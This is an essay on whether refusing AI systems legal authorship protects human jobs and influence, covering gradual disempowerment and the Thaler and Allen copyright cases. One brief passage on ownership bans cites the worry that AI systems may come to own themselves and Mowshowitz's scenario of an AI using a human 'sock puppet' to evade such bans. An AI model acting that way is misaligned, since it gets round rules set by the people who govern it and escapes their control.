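# Can refusing AI legal authorship protect human economic roles?

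## How refusing AI authorship could protect human work

Copyright and patent law give the makers of new things a temporary right to stop others from copying their work. A novelist can stop a rival publisher from printing her book, and an engineer with a patent can stop a rival factory from building his pump. For most of the history of these laws, only people could write novels or design pumps, so it hardly mattered whether the statutes required a human maker. It matters now because generative AI can produce text, pictures, music and program code on request. Most of the courts and government offices that have faced the question have decided that an AI system cannot be an author or an inventor.

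Some commentators hope that refusing AI authorship will protect human work. They reason that if a studio or a drug company can get exclusive rights only over things that people helped to make, it must keep hiring people, however capable machines become. In *The Secret Weapon Against AI Dominance*, the law professors Noti-Victor and Tang (2026) expect the copyright status of AI output to matter more for creative workers than the lawsuits over training data. The idea also interests people outside the arts, because some researchers now argue that ordinary people's political and economic standing depends on their work being needed.

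### What people lose when nobody needs their labour

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out that argument at length. The title refers to the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human contributions step by step, without a sudden takeover. No single system has to malfunction for this to happen. Firms, ministries and consumers each choose the option that is cheaper or better, and together these choices leave people with little say. Earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk mostly imagined a system that escapes control, or a group of people who misuse one.

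The argument starts from the fact that economies and states serve people tolerably well, though nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people vote, strike, boycott and regulate, but Kulveit and colleagues think the main reason is that economies and states depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee mainly because someone pays her for useful work, and the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it earn their money the same way. Nobody designed this arrangement to support people, but it does so as long as production needs workers.

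States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. A government that wants an educated workforce has a reason to build schools, and one that recruits its army from the general population has a reason to extend political rights. Officials and police officers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier states", whose governments live on oil revenue or similar rents, to illustrate what happens when this dependence weakens. Such a government collects little tax, its citizens take less part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, takes the comparison further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are fairly high. Those two countries do suggest that a population can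 live comfortably on money from its government and still have very little say over that government.

Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work the machines could not do. AI may be able to do that work too. If so, workers would no longer receive most of the income, strikers would lose leverage because employers could replace them with AI, and governments would get their revenue from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise for some years as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is roughly right, rising wages are poor evidence that workers are safe.

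Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, perhaps through shares or a universal basic income, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Redistribution does not settle the matter in their view, because people can keep their wealth and still lose power. A state that supports everyone out of AI revenue has economic leverage over its citizens, who have lost the leverage they held as taxpayers. Owning capital may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

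The thesis has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the conclusion but doubts that taxation is the crucial link between states and citizens. He argues that ordinary people already have little influence, and that much of it comes from their ability to rebel or stop working. His version makes labour even more important. Someone who wants to slow disempowerment would look for rules that keep firms dependent on people, and the refusal to recognise AI authors appears to be one that already exists.

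### Copyright, patents, trade secrets and legal personhood

Copyright is the right to control the copying, adaptation and performance of an original work for a limited time. *Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives the two main requirements in American law. The work must have a fixed form, which rules out something that keeps changing, such as a garden, and it must be original, meaning that it comes from its author, though it need not be wholly new. The right arises without registration. American law usually treats work that employees create as part of their job as "work made for hire" and gives the copyright to the employer from the start. Under the human authorship requirement, copyright protects only what a human created.

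A patent covers an invention, which in the United States means a new and useful process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter. To get one, the applicant must describe how the invention works, and an examiner checks that it is new and not obvious, among other things. The owner then gets exclusivity, the legal right to stop others from copying or using the invention, usually for twenty years from the filing date. This right is stronger than copyright because it applies even to a rival who came up with the same invention independently. Inventorship is the legal status of being the person who devised the patented invention, and a US application must name that person.

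Trade secret protection, by contrast, requires no application or named author and has no fixed term. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) describes trade secrets as rights over confidential information that the holder may sell or license, and it treats unauthorised acquisition, use or disclosure by others as an unfair practice. A firm whose AI system finds a better recipe for a coating can protect the recipe by keeping it secret, whether or not any person devised it. The protection is fragile, because a competitor who works out the recipe honestly may use it. It also does not help with songs or films, which earn money only when the public hears or sees them.

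Legal personhood is the capacity to hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. Both humans and companies have it, which is how a company can own a factory or a catalogue of songs. It is easy to confuse with authorship, partly because American copyright law blurs the two. The Copyright Act of 1909 provided that "author" includes an employer in the case of works made for hire. The law professor Mark Lemley has asked why other artificial entities could not be authors if corporations can. Kilgour (2026) answers in *The Founders’ Case for Human Authorship in the Age of AI* that a work made for hire still begins with a human creative act, and that the statute only determines who gets the rights.

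### Three refusals that people often confuse

When people say that the law does not recognise AI as an author, they may have any of these rules in mind:

- Nobody may name an AI system as the author or inventor.
- AI output without human input gets no protection, whoever's name is on the form.
- An AI system may not own anything, including a copyright or a patent.

A greeting card company that used to pay a group of illustrators might now use an image model to produce thousands of designs overnight, with one employee looking after the computer. If the only rule in force is a ban on naming an AI system as author, the company can comply just by typing in the employee's name. As her employer, it owns the copyright and can sue anyone who copies the cards, exactly as it could when it paid illustrators.

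Britain adopted much the same arrangement in 1988. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a British act of that year gives fifty years of protection to works that a computer generates with no human author, and names the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Hong Kong, India and New Zealand have similar provisions, though it is unclear how any of them applies to today's AI systems. Under such a law, the firm that runs an AI system may still get exclusive rights to its output, even though the machine is never the author.

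If the law denies protection to anything a machine made alone, every competitor can freely reprint the card company's designs. Putting the employee's name on the form does not help, at least if the company tells the truth about how it made the designs. Only this rule gives the company a reason to pay an illustrator, because exclusive rights require some real human authorship in the cards. The United States takes this position in copyright. The Copyright Office holds that protection does not extend to purely AI-generated material, or to material where a human had too little control over the expression.

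The ban on AI ownership doesn't affect the card company, which always meant to own the designs itself. The ban addresses a different worry, raised by Kulveit and colleagues, that some AI systems may come to "effectively own themselves". They list restrictions on AI ownership of assets among the measures worth considering, while *How to Count AIs* (2026) instead defends giving AI agents a corporate form. A ban on ownership might keep wealth with humans without preserving any jobs. Like the ban on naming, it might also be evaded by using a human stand-in. Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do about an AI system that gets a human to act as its "sock puppet", which he expects many people to agree to.

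### Four conditions for protecting human roles

Tang (2025), in *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy*, argues for denying protection to AI output in order to protect workers. Copyright and patent law, Tang argues, have long divided rights between individual creators and the firms that use their work, and a human authorship requirement favours creators by leaving them with something to sell that a firm cannot get from a machine. Tang does not rely on the standard justification of copyright, that it encourages people to produce more works, because this gives no reason to insist on a human author. If anything, it favours protecting AI output, since firms spend money on generating, selecting and marketing it. Tang is also unpersuaded by attempts to find something innately human in creativity, because so much commercial creation already happens collectively inside large companies.

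Kilgour defends the same requirement on civic grounds: a republic needs a critical mass of citizens who write, create and invent, and sending the rewards elsewhere may erode it. Both are arguments for having the rule. Whether the rule keeps anyone in work is a further question, and the answer is yes only if four things are true together:

1. The law withholds protection unless a human contributed.
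2. The firm needs that protection.
3. The cheapest way to qualify takes substantial human work.
4. The pay or the bargaining power goes to the people who do that work.

If any of them fails, either the firm can do without human work or the workers get nothing much out of supplying it.

US officials have repeatedly refused to protect AI output, but the legal basis for this is weaker than those refusals suggest. Tang notes that neither the US Copyright Act nor the Patent Act expressly limits protection to human-made works; the limit comes from agency guidance and lower-court decisions. Lemley, whom Tang quotes, has called a system with no protection for AI output "unlikely to be politically sustainable". In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that nobody had made the case for extra protection, partly out of concern that large amounts of machine-made material would crowd out human authors.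 But Congress could change the rule, and the firms with most to gain would presumably lobby for that.

Refusing copyright to AI output gives a firm a reason to hire people only if the firm needs copyright. Exclusivity is worth most when a work is expensive to make and cheap to copy, and AI lowers the cost of making it. Tang and several co-signatories argued in comments to the Copyright Office that AI output needs no copyright because producers whose costs are close to zero can compete with imitators anyway. This is a good argument against extending copyright to AI output, but it also weakens the hope that refusing to do so will protect human work, since a firm that can compete without copyright has no reason to hire a person to get it.

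Some early evidence suggests that many buyers don't care much about enforcing copyright. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a 2024 study of online labour markets in which postings for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% after the release of ChatGPT, and those for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. These falls happened even though the US Copyright Office had required a human creator since at least 1973. The study doesn't show whether they would have been larger without that requirement, but a client who wants a product description or a quick illustration probably never cared much about being able to sue over it.

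**Qualifying must take substantial human work.** The protection depends on the minimum human contribution, meaning the least human work that secures copyright or a patent for something made with AI. The Copyright Office decides case by case. It considers prompts alone insufficient with current technology, but it accepts creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated material. It also regards a film with AI-made special effects as protected, though the effects by themselves are not. Blaszczyk's *Posthuman Copyright* argues that the threshold is so low that the human authorship requirement may be mere rhetoric. If a day of arranging can secure rights in something that used to take a team a year, most of the team will lose their jobs even though the firm satisfies the law.

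A firm may also skip the day of arranging and falsely claim that someone did it. The requirement for a human author or inventor is only as effective as someone's ability to detect nominal ones, who are named on the work but contributed little to it.

A legal requirement for human authors does not by itself make them well paid. Employers own works made for hire, so an employee's share depends on what she or her union can negotiate. Even authors who keep their copyrights depend on the market for them. Tang discusses the American case in which a court blocked the merger of the publishers Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster. The merged company would have held 49% of the market for the rights to expected bestsellers, and the court found that authors' advances would fall. Publishers could not do without these authors' work, but the price still depended on how many publishers were bidding.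 The same reasoning applies with more force to a job that consists of adding the legally required human contribution, which will not pay much if almost anyone can do it.

A count of surviving jobs would be a poor measure of success, because a job can survive without being a meaningful economic role. Such a role is paid work in which a person's judgement changes the result and gives that person some bargaining power. Bargaining power is part of the definition because, according to the disempowerment argument, institutions stayed responsive to people who could withhold something those institutions needed. An art director who throws out most of what the model produces and redraws the rest has such a role, at least while the company would find her hard to replace. An employee who only lends her name to greeting cards does not, even if her salary is the same. A job can also continue on paper while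 the person doing it exercises less and less judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents, and warns that such teams may win on efficiency while their output drifts away from human values.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps and to be less effective where few countries adopt them. They add that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. An authorship rule is milder than most such limits because it forbids nothing. A firm may use as much AI as it likes and forgo the exclusive rights, which makes the rule easy to live with but also easy to opt out of. A workaround here means any way for a firm to profit from AI output without the human work that the rule was meant to require. For each case below, from a single machine-made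 picture to American state laws on personhood, the test is whether the four conditions hold and whether the work left for people amounts to a meaningful role.

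## One machine-made picture in the United States, India and Britain

*A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, as reproduced in SpicyIP's *Originality Without Authorship* (2026), shows railway tracks running through a stone archway surrounded by dense greenery, in distorted, dreamlike colours. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler built the AI system that generated it. He has tried to register the picture for copyright in two countries, and in both he refused to list himself as its author.

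Most people who use an image generator can claim some credit for the result, if only for wording the prompt, but Thaler claimed none. Officials therefore had to decide whether a picture could have copyright when the applicant himself said no person had made it. American officials and judges decided that it could not. An Indian official decided that it could, but also refused to list the machine as the author. Britain has had a statute covering such works since 1988, though its government would now prefer to remove it.

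### The American refusal

Thaler applied to the U.S. Copyright Office in May 2019. He listed the "Creativity Machine", his name for the system, as the author and himself only as the claimant, the person who would own the copyright. He described the picture as created autonomously by a machine. The Office refused because no human being had created it. Thaler thought the human authorship rule was wrong and asked for reconsideration twice, but each time he confirmed that the work lacked "traditional human authorship".

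Thaler then sued, and on 18 March 2025 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the leading American decision. The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the court, looked at what its other provisions imply about authors. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and when an author dies, certain rights pass to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren. An owner must sign a document to transfer a copyright. The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and it defines a joint work by the authors' intention to merge their contributions. Machines have no property, families, signatures, home countries or intentions. Where the Act mentions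 machines, it treats them as tools that somebody owns and repairs.

The court acknowledged that none of these provisions was decisive alone. A childless novelist is still an author, and married women in nineteenth-century America wrote books that had copyright, although the law of the time barred them from owning it. The court relied on the provisions together and on history. The Copyright Office had discussed computer authorship in 1966 and wrote the human authorship requirement into its manual in 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act. A commission that Congress set up in 1974 later compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter. The court inferred that Congress had used "author" in its settled sense.

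This is a persuasive account of what Congress meant in 1976, but it is less helpful in deciding what the law should be now. The commission called computers inert on the grounds that they do only what someone directs them to do, which poorly describes a system whose owner could not have predicted the picture. The court left that argument to Congress, but added that a ban on machine authors is unlikely to reduce the supply of new works, since machines do not respond to economic incentives.

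Companies are harder to reconcile with the court's reading, because they have no widows or natural lifespans either, yet American law treats them as the legal authors of what their employees make. Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, which would make him the author as its employer, but the court disagreed. Under the statute, an employer is "considered the author" of a work made for hire, and Millett read "considered" to mean that a human creator's authorship passes instantly to the employer. If Congress had wanted non-humans to be authors in their own right, it could have written that the employer "is" the author. On this reading, a company gets a copyright only when a human made the work, and a machine has no authorship to pass on.

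This part of the ruling probably matters more to human workers than the refusal to call the machine an author. If a machine could count as an employee for this purpose, any firm with an image generator would own the copyright in everything the generator produced, even if no person contributed anything.

The court did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, so it remains unclear whether Congress could drop the requirement. It also did not decide whether making and using the machine could have made Thaler the picture's author. He had not raised that argument before the Copyright Office, and it was too late to raise it in the district court.

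The court also stressed that the law does not prohibit copyright in works made "by or with the assistance of artificial intelligence". The author only has to be human, and the court described that human as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Read literally, this could include someone who only started the program. The court expressly avoided deciding how much that person must contribute. The Copyright Office is stricter and does not accept prompts alone as a sufficient contribution.

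On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, without giving reasons. A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on the merits, so it does not support Bomboy's conclusion, in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026), that the justices agreed with the lower court. The government's lawyer had argued that the dispute was only about naming a machine as author and raised no broader question about works people create using AI. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026), points out that the Court may still take up the human authorship requirement in a later case. Until it does, the appeals court's decision stands.

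### India's search for the "mastermind"

Thaler filed an application for the same picture in India in May 2022, this time calling the machine DABUS. He still had no decision nearly four years later, and he went to court. Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, reports that the Delhi High Court told the Copyright Office to decide within about eight weeks. The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), dated 31 August, rejected the application for very different reasons from the American ones.

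Since 1994, Indian law has defined the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work ...". Thaler argued that this was DABUS, because the machine had determined the final form of the image and he was only an "upstream" cause. The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, decided that it was Thaler. By Thaler's own account, he had designed and trained the system, taken the photographs it learned from, chosen thesaurus entries and sentences for it, written short descriptions linking the words to the pictures, and started the process. He gave it no text prompt and did not intervene while it produced the image. The Registrar found his role sufficient, reasoning that the law recognizes "the mastermind behind the creation of the work" and not the autonomy of the tool.

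The idea of a mastermind comes from American cases, which the Registrar used as guidance without treating them as binding. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a camera had recorded it. The US Copyright Office had cited the same case when it turned Thaler down. The case can support both decisions because the photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the scene, so he was responsible for both the picture's existence and its appearance. Thaler was responsible for his picture's existence but, as he insisted, not for its composition. The Americans required a human contribution to the composition, while the Registrar required only that a legally recognised person had caused this particular picture to exist.

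The picture also had to be original. The Indian office had objected, among other things, that a neural network completing statistical patterns could not supply the creativity that Indian law requires. The Registrar rejected that objection and treated originality as a property of the picture. Nothing in the file showed that DABUS had copied an existing work, and the arrangement of shapes and colours had at least the minimal creativity required. A person did not need to have chosen every visual element. Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India* cautions that the Registrar found no evidence of copying, which is weaker than finding that the machine created the image independently.

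The application failed because Thaler would not change the form. At a hearing in June 2026 the Registrar offered to let him enter himself as author, but he declined unless the register also recognised DABUS as the generator. His lawyers had earlier compared DABUS to a company or a Hindu idol, both of which Indian law can treat as legal persons, but they dropped that argument and accepted that the system could not own or transfer anything. There was therefore no legal way for copyright to pass from DABUS, the supposed author, to Thaler, the supposed owner.

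The order left Thaler free to seek protection with himself as the author. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright disputes, judged that the same strategy had served him much better in India than in the United States. He appealed instead, so the Indian position could still change. Thyagarajan, in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*, reports that on 26 November 2026 the High Court asked the Registrar to respond and listed the next hearing for March 2027.

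The decision's scope is also unclear. The Registrar held that owning or developing a machine does not make someone the author of everything it produces, and that the person's acts must be closely connected to the particular work. Thaler built his own system and fed it his own photographs, but most people who generate pictures use a commercial tool that a company trained on other people's images. Identifying the human author may be harder in such cases, according to MLex's *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users*. The user who typed the prompt, the company that trained the model and the user's employer could each claim to have caused the work.

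The Registrar also did not settle whether that "person" could be a company. Under the order, the word includes companies where the statute permits, and Indian law already treats a film's producer, which may be a company, as its author. If the courts take the same view of computer-generated works, a firm could register AI output as its own without naming any employee.

### Britain's computer-generated works

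Thaler has not taken the picture to a British court, but the Indian clause resembles an older British one. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes whoever arranged for a computer to generate a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work its author. Thaler would be the obvious candidate for *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, since he built, trained and started the machine. For a picture from a commercial image generator, the author might be the user or the developer.

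The British provision is also in tension with the requirement that such works be original. Lawyers usually explain originality in terms of an author's own creative choices, but section 9(3) applies only when no human author made any. The Indian order's approach, which judges originality from the picture and deals with authorship separately, would avoid this problem, but British courts would not have to follow it. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, a recent government consultation found that the provision was uncertain and that few people relied on it.

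That consultation ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and the UK Government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *A masterclass in can-kicking*, reports that the government supported abolishing section 9(3). Osborne Clarke (2026), another law firm, reports no concrete policy decisions and expects ministers to gather more information about computer-generated works. The two accounts are compatible because the government will keep the provision under review "with a preference to remove" it, according to *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a post from the law blog IPKat.

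Little seems to have happened since. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter dated 13 October, the chair of the culture committee complained that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take. She also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject. She did not mention computer-generated works in any of her six questions, which suggests that section 9(3) is not a high priority. It remains in force, and the government would like to remove it but has not committed to doing so.

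The government says it would remove section 9(3) to encourage and protect human creativity. According to the IPKat post, repeal is likely to end protection for purely AI-generated works but leave it possible for works people make with AI's help, which is roughly the American position. The government also notes in its report that the United States and China both invest far more in AI than Britain does without specifically providing copyright for AI-generated works, although Chinese courts have found copyright in some cases. Those countries have many other advantages, so the comparison proves little about copyright, but it does make it hard to argue that Britain needs section 9(3) to attract AI companies.

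### Refusing the title without requiring the work

None of the three countries would list Thaler's machine as the author. They differ over whether other people may copy the picture. As the record stands, an American poster company can print *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* without permission. In India, Thaler could probably stop the company once he accepted that he was the author. In Britain, he would have a good argument for doing the same under section 9(3), while that section remains in force.

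The American rule gives an employer such as the greeting card company a reason to pay an illustrator, and the British one does not. The British requirement adds nothing to the wage bill, because every firm that uses AI already has someone who made the arrangements by choosing the system, setting it up and starting it. India's test is somewhat more demanding. The Registrar held that owning the machine was not enough, and relied on the fact that Thaler had designed and configured the system, supplied the photographs and texts, and started the process that produced this picture. Even so, the work that counted was an engineer's preparation of the system, and nobody had to draw.

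Refusing to name the machine as an author can also make it harder to see what people did. One of Thaler's arguments in India was that leaving DABUS off the register would give him full credit for a picture he did not create and may not have had the skill to create. He thought this would treat AI output as equal to the work of human artists and diminish their authorship. Thaler was campaigning for his machine, so the argument is self-interested, but it has some force. An Indian buyer who saw only Thaler's name could not tell whether he had painted the picture himself. The Registrar did not rule out a neutral note about how a work was made, and left that question for a properly framed request.

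A country could therefore require disclosure of AI use while refusing to list any machine as an author, and decide separately whether the output deserves protection.

### Choosing a more permissive country

When one country refuses protection, a firm can try another, as Thaler has openly done. ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes India as the latest stage of an international campaign that has covered eighteen jurisdictions for patents but only the United States and India for copyright. He did not need to move his business or make the picture again. His Indian application gave the United States as the place of first publication, and the Registrar raised objections about authorship, originality and ownership, but not about the picture's American origin. A Californian company could presumably do the same with pictures that get no protection at home.

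This workaround is limited because copyright operates country by country. With an Indian copyright, the company can stop a printer in Delhi from copying the picture, but not one in Denver. It gains exclusive rights in India without employing an illustrator, and how much it benefits depends on where it earns its money.

The United States has the strictest rule of the large markets, and a design with enough human authorship to qualify there will generally qualify in India and Britain too. A firm that sells worldwide may therefore find it simplest to make every design to the American standard, so the American rule can affect how firms work for customers in countries that don't share it. This effect would depend heavily on Congress keeping the rule. A firm that sells mainly to Indian customers has little reason to care what American law requires.

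### Is the American requirement only rhetoric?

The American rule may be the one that sustains human work, but Blaszczyk thinks it is very weak. In his reading, the appeals court praised human authors while accepting that works generated by or with AI may get copyright and that corporations may own them. In a shorter commentary, Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, he welcomed the result but expected its practical effect to be "thin". He does not want copyright for machines, but he argues that copyright has favoured corporations over human authors for more than a century, and that a law that really protected human authors would change who gets the money.

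The Illusion of More blog post *A Response to Post Humanist Copyright Paper by Matt Blaszczyk* argues that imprecise or emotional language does not make a legal principle a fiction, and disputes that copyright serves only corporations. One of its examples is Bill Westwood, a medical illustrator who has enforced his copyrights about twenty times in a career of more than sixty years. His example is good evidence that individuals can benefit from copyright. It is less relevant to the human authorship requirement, because he drew his own pictures and would have had the same rights if the law also protected machine output. He would then have faced competition from publishers who no longer needed to hire him.

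Thaler's own defeat is better evidence against Blaszczyk. The rule denied copyright to the picture, and it would deny it to any other picture made the same way. Some people outside the courts seem to have noticed. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes social media users who tell the makers of popular AI content that they will copy it because it has no copyright. One recent target was a viral video by an AI artist called Antrofrog. Such users may be wrong about the law, since someone who makes a video with AI may own what they contributed to it. But the threat shows that even a suspected lack of protection can have practical consequences for a creator.

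But Thaler lost because of facts he volunteered. The Copyright Office's Review Board relied on his statement that no human had made a creative contribution, which he repeated whenever the Office gave him an opening to say otherwise. A business that wanted the copyright would behave differently. Morgan Lewis advises companies to make sure that a human contributes creatively, to name that person as the author, and to keep records such as the prompts. The Office reports that it has registered "hundreds" of works that incorporate AI and have a human author. Following this advice takes some employee time and record-keeping, but it doesn't obviously require employing a department of illustrators.

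The time required depends on how many works the firm wants to protect. Suppose the card company generates 3,000 designs in a night, and ten minutes of redrawing would secure a copyright in each. Protecting them all would take 500 hours, enough work for several people. But most of the designs will never sell, and if an editor picks the thirty most promising before publication, redrawing them takes five hours. Ten minutes is only an assumption, and the Office may demand considerably more. Still, a rule can remove protection from an enormous quantity of machine output and create very little employment, because firms will do the human work only on the few designs they expect to be worth copying.

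The requirement has a definite legal effect on output that nobody has worked on, so "rhetoric" is too strong a word for it. It prevents a company from claiming exclusive rights over everything its machines produce, which benefits competitors and the public. Blaszczyk is more convincing on the narrower point that the rule does little for human authors, at least if the human contribution it requires is as small as he believes. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* does not settle how small that contribution can be, because Thaler offered the court no human contribution to assess.

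### The four conditions

Of the three countries, only the United States denies protection to a picture like Thaler's. India would protect it under the Registrar's reasoning, and Britain probably would until it repeals section 9(3).

Neither of Thaler's cases shows whether firms need the protection, because both were disputes about registration in which no rival had copied the picture and no sales had been lost. Thaler wanted official recognition of what his machine had done, so he turned down a form of protection that the Indian Registrar had practically offered him and that a company interested in revenue would have accepted.

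In India, the least a person could do to qualify as an author was to gather the photographs and texts, configure the system and start it. That is real work, but a firm could reuse much of it for later pictures. The Registrar would still look for a connection to each one. In the United States, the minimum contribution required is still unknown for someone who does claim to have contributed.

Thaler was the engineer, the operator and the prospective owner, so he had nobody else to pay or bargain with. In a larger firm, engineers and operators would do this work, and their employer would normally own the copyright. Some of these workers might have meaningful roles, because their judgement affects what the machine can produce and they may be hard to replace. The illustrators who used to draw the pictures would gain nothing from the Indian or British rule unless the firm needed them for something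 else.

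## A picture made with 624 prompts, and how much human work is enough

Unlike Thaler, who insisted that no person had made his picture, Jason Allen says he put more than 100 hours into *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The picture shows robed figures in an ornate hall, facing a huge round window full of light. Allen made it with Midjourney, which turns written descriptions into pictures, and it won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office refused to register it.

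Allen is suing the Office in a federal court in Colorado. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* left open how much a person must contribute, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* predicts that Allen's case will probably produce the first court decision to address this directly. Romano Law treated the case as undecided on 7 July 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. For now, firms must rely on the Office's decisions, which are more permissive than Allen's defeat suggests.

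### Allen's method and the refusals

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in January, reconstructs the method from Allen's letters. He entered text prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced a grid of four images each time, giving him roughly 2,500 candidates. He chose one, asked for variations on it, and accepted one of the results. Then he enlarged it, used Photoshop to fix flaws and "beautify" details, and enlarged it again with another AI program. If the whole job took 100 hours, he spent just under ten minutes per prompt.

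Allen applied for registration in September 2022 as the sole author and did not mention AI. The examiner knew from press coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked for the prompts. Allen would say only in general terms that they covered things such as the subject, tone, colours, composition and style. He argued that disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick.

The examiner then said the Office would consider registering the creative work Allen had done himself in Photoshop if he gave up any claim to the part Midjourney had generated. Allen declined because he wanted rights in the whole picture. The Office refused the application and upheld the refusal twice, the second time in September 2023.

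The Office now tells the court that Allen could probably have had a registration if he had accepted. That registration would have given him little protection, because the edited picture is nearly identical to the Midjourney original, which the Office believes anyone may copy. The Office printed the two side by side in its court filing.

### The camera argument

Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. Photographers get copyright even when chance plays a large part in the result, so he accuses the Office of demanding more control from AI users than it has ever demanded from anyone else. He cites a 1951 decision in which the judges imagined an engraver who flinches at a clap of thunder and accidentally produces a new version of the picture he is copying. They thought the engraver could adopt the accident and copyright it. Allen also argues that nobody could call his picture ordinary, since it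 "literally won a state art competition", a line from his motion quoted at the top of IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025).

The Office objects that Allen did not supply the picture's creativity, not that the picture lacks it. Copyright protects expression, the particular form that someone gives to an idea, but not the idea itself. Oscar Wilde's photographer supplied expression by arranging the scene himself. Even so, photographers do not own everything in the frame. In a case about a picture of a girl riding piggyback on her father, the court gave the photographer no rights in the pose, the clothes or the church behind them. The startled engraver differs from Allen because he made the slip with his own hand. The Office compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting. The painter is still the author even if the collector gives general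 directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one.

The Office has good evidence that prompts gave Midjourney users little control. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve very different green owls. A request for a white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears and one with an ear missing. Midjourney warned users that it would randomise whatever they left out, and that a prompt for a party with "no cake" would probably produce an image with a cake. The Office also saw no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts had affected how the system handled the last one. He could accept a whole image or reject it and try again.

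This seems a sufficient answer on authorship, but it responds less well to Allen's complaint about unequal treatment. A tourist who spends a few seconds photographing a cathedral with her phone normally owns a copyright, though a narrow one. She qualifies because she chose where to point the phone and when to press the button, and those choices fixed what the picture looks like. Allen made many more choices, but each was among pictures the machine had already composed. The law distinguishes the two by the kind of contribution they made, regardless of how much work it took.

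Even a victory might not get Allen his certificate. The Office argues that the judge may only send the application back for another look.

### What the Office accepts

In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office extended this reasoning to prompts in general, at least with the technology of the time. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes one of the Office's tests, which used a long, detailed prompt for a cat in a robe. The picture included a human hand and clothes under the robe, neither of which the prompt had mentioned.

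Repeating the process does not help establish authorship. Allen's supporters see his 624 attempts as evidence of authorship, but the Office thinks they show that he could not get what he wanted by asking for it. The Office relies on *Feist*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision about a telephone directory, which held that hard work alone ("sweat of the brow") cannot earn a copyright. *Feist* requires creativity, though only a very small amount.

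The argument does not depend on randomness. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that Midjourney users can fix a number called a seed, after which the same prompt gives nearly the same picture every time. But being able to reproduce a picture does not mean the user decided what is in it.

The rules for everything other than prompts are much easier to satisfy. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* describes them as covering creative selection and arrangement, creative changes to the output, and any of a person's own work that remains perceptible in it.

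An applicant must disclose any AI-generated material that makes up more than a trivial part of the work and exclude it from the claim. A brief statement is enough, and it doesn't have to list tools or percentages. The Office has long asked the same of a publisher who adds an introduction and pictures to an old novel. Leaving the statement out is risky, since a court in New Mexico has invalidated a registration whose owner knowingly failed to exclude another person's material. But the Office handles about half a million applications a year and learned about Allen's use of AI from the news, so it depends largely on applicants' honesty.

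American owners generally have to register before they can sue, so a firm that expects copying has a practical reason to satisfy the Office.

### A comic book and a slice of cheese

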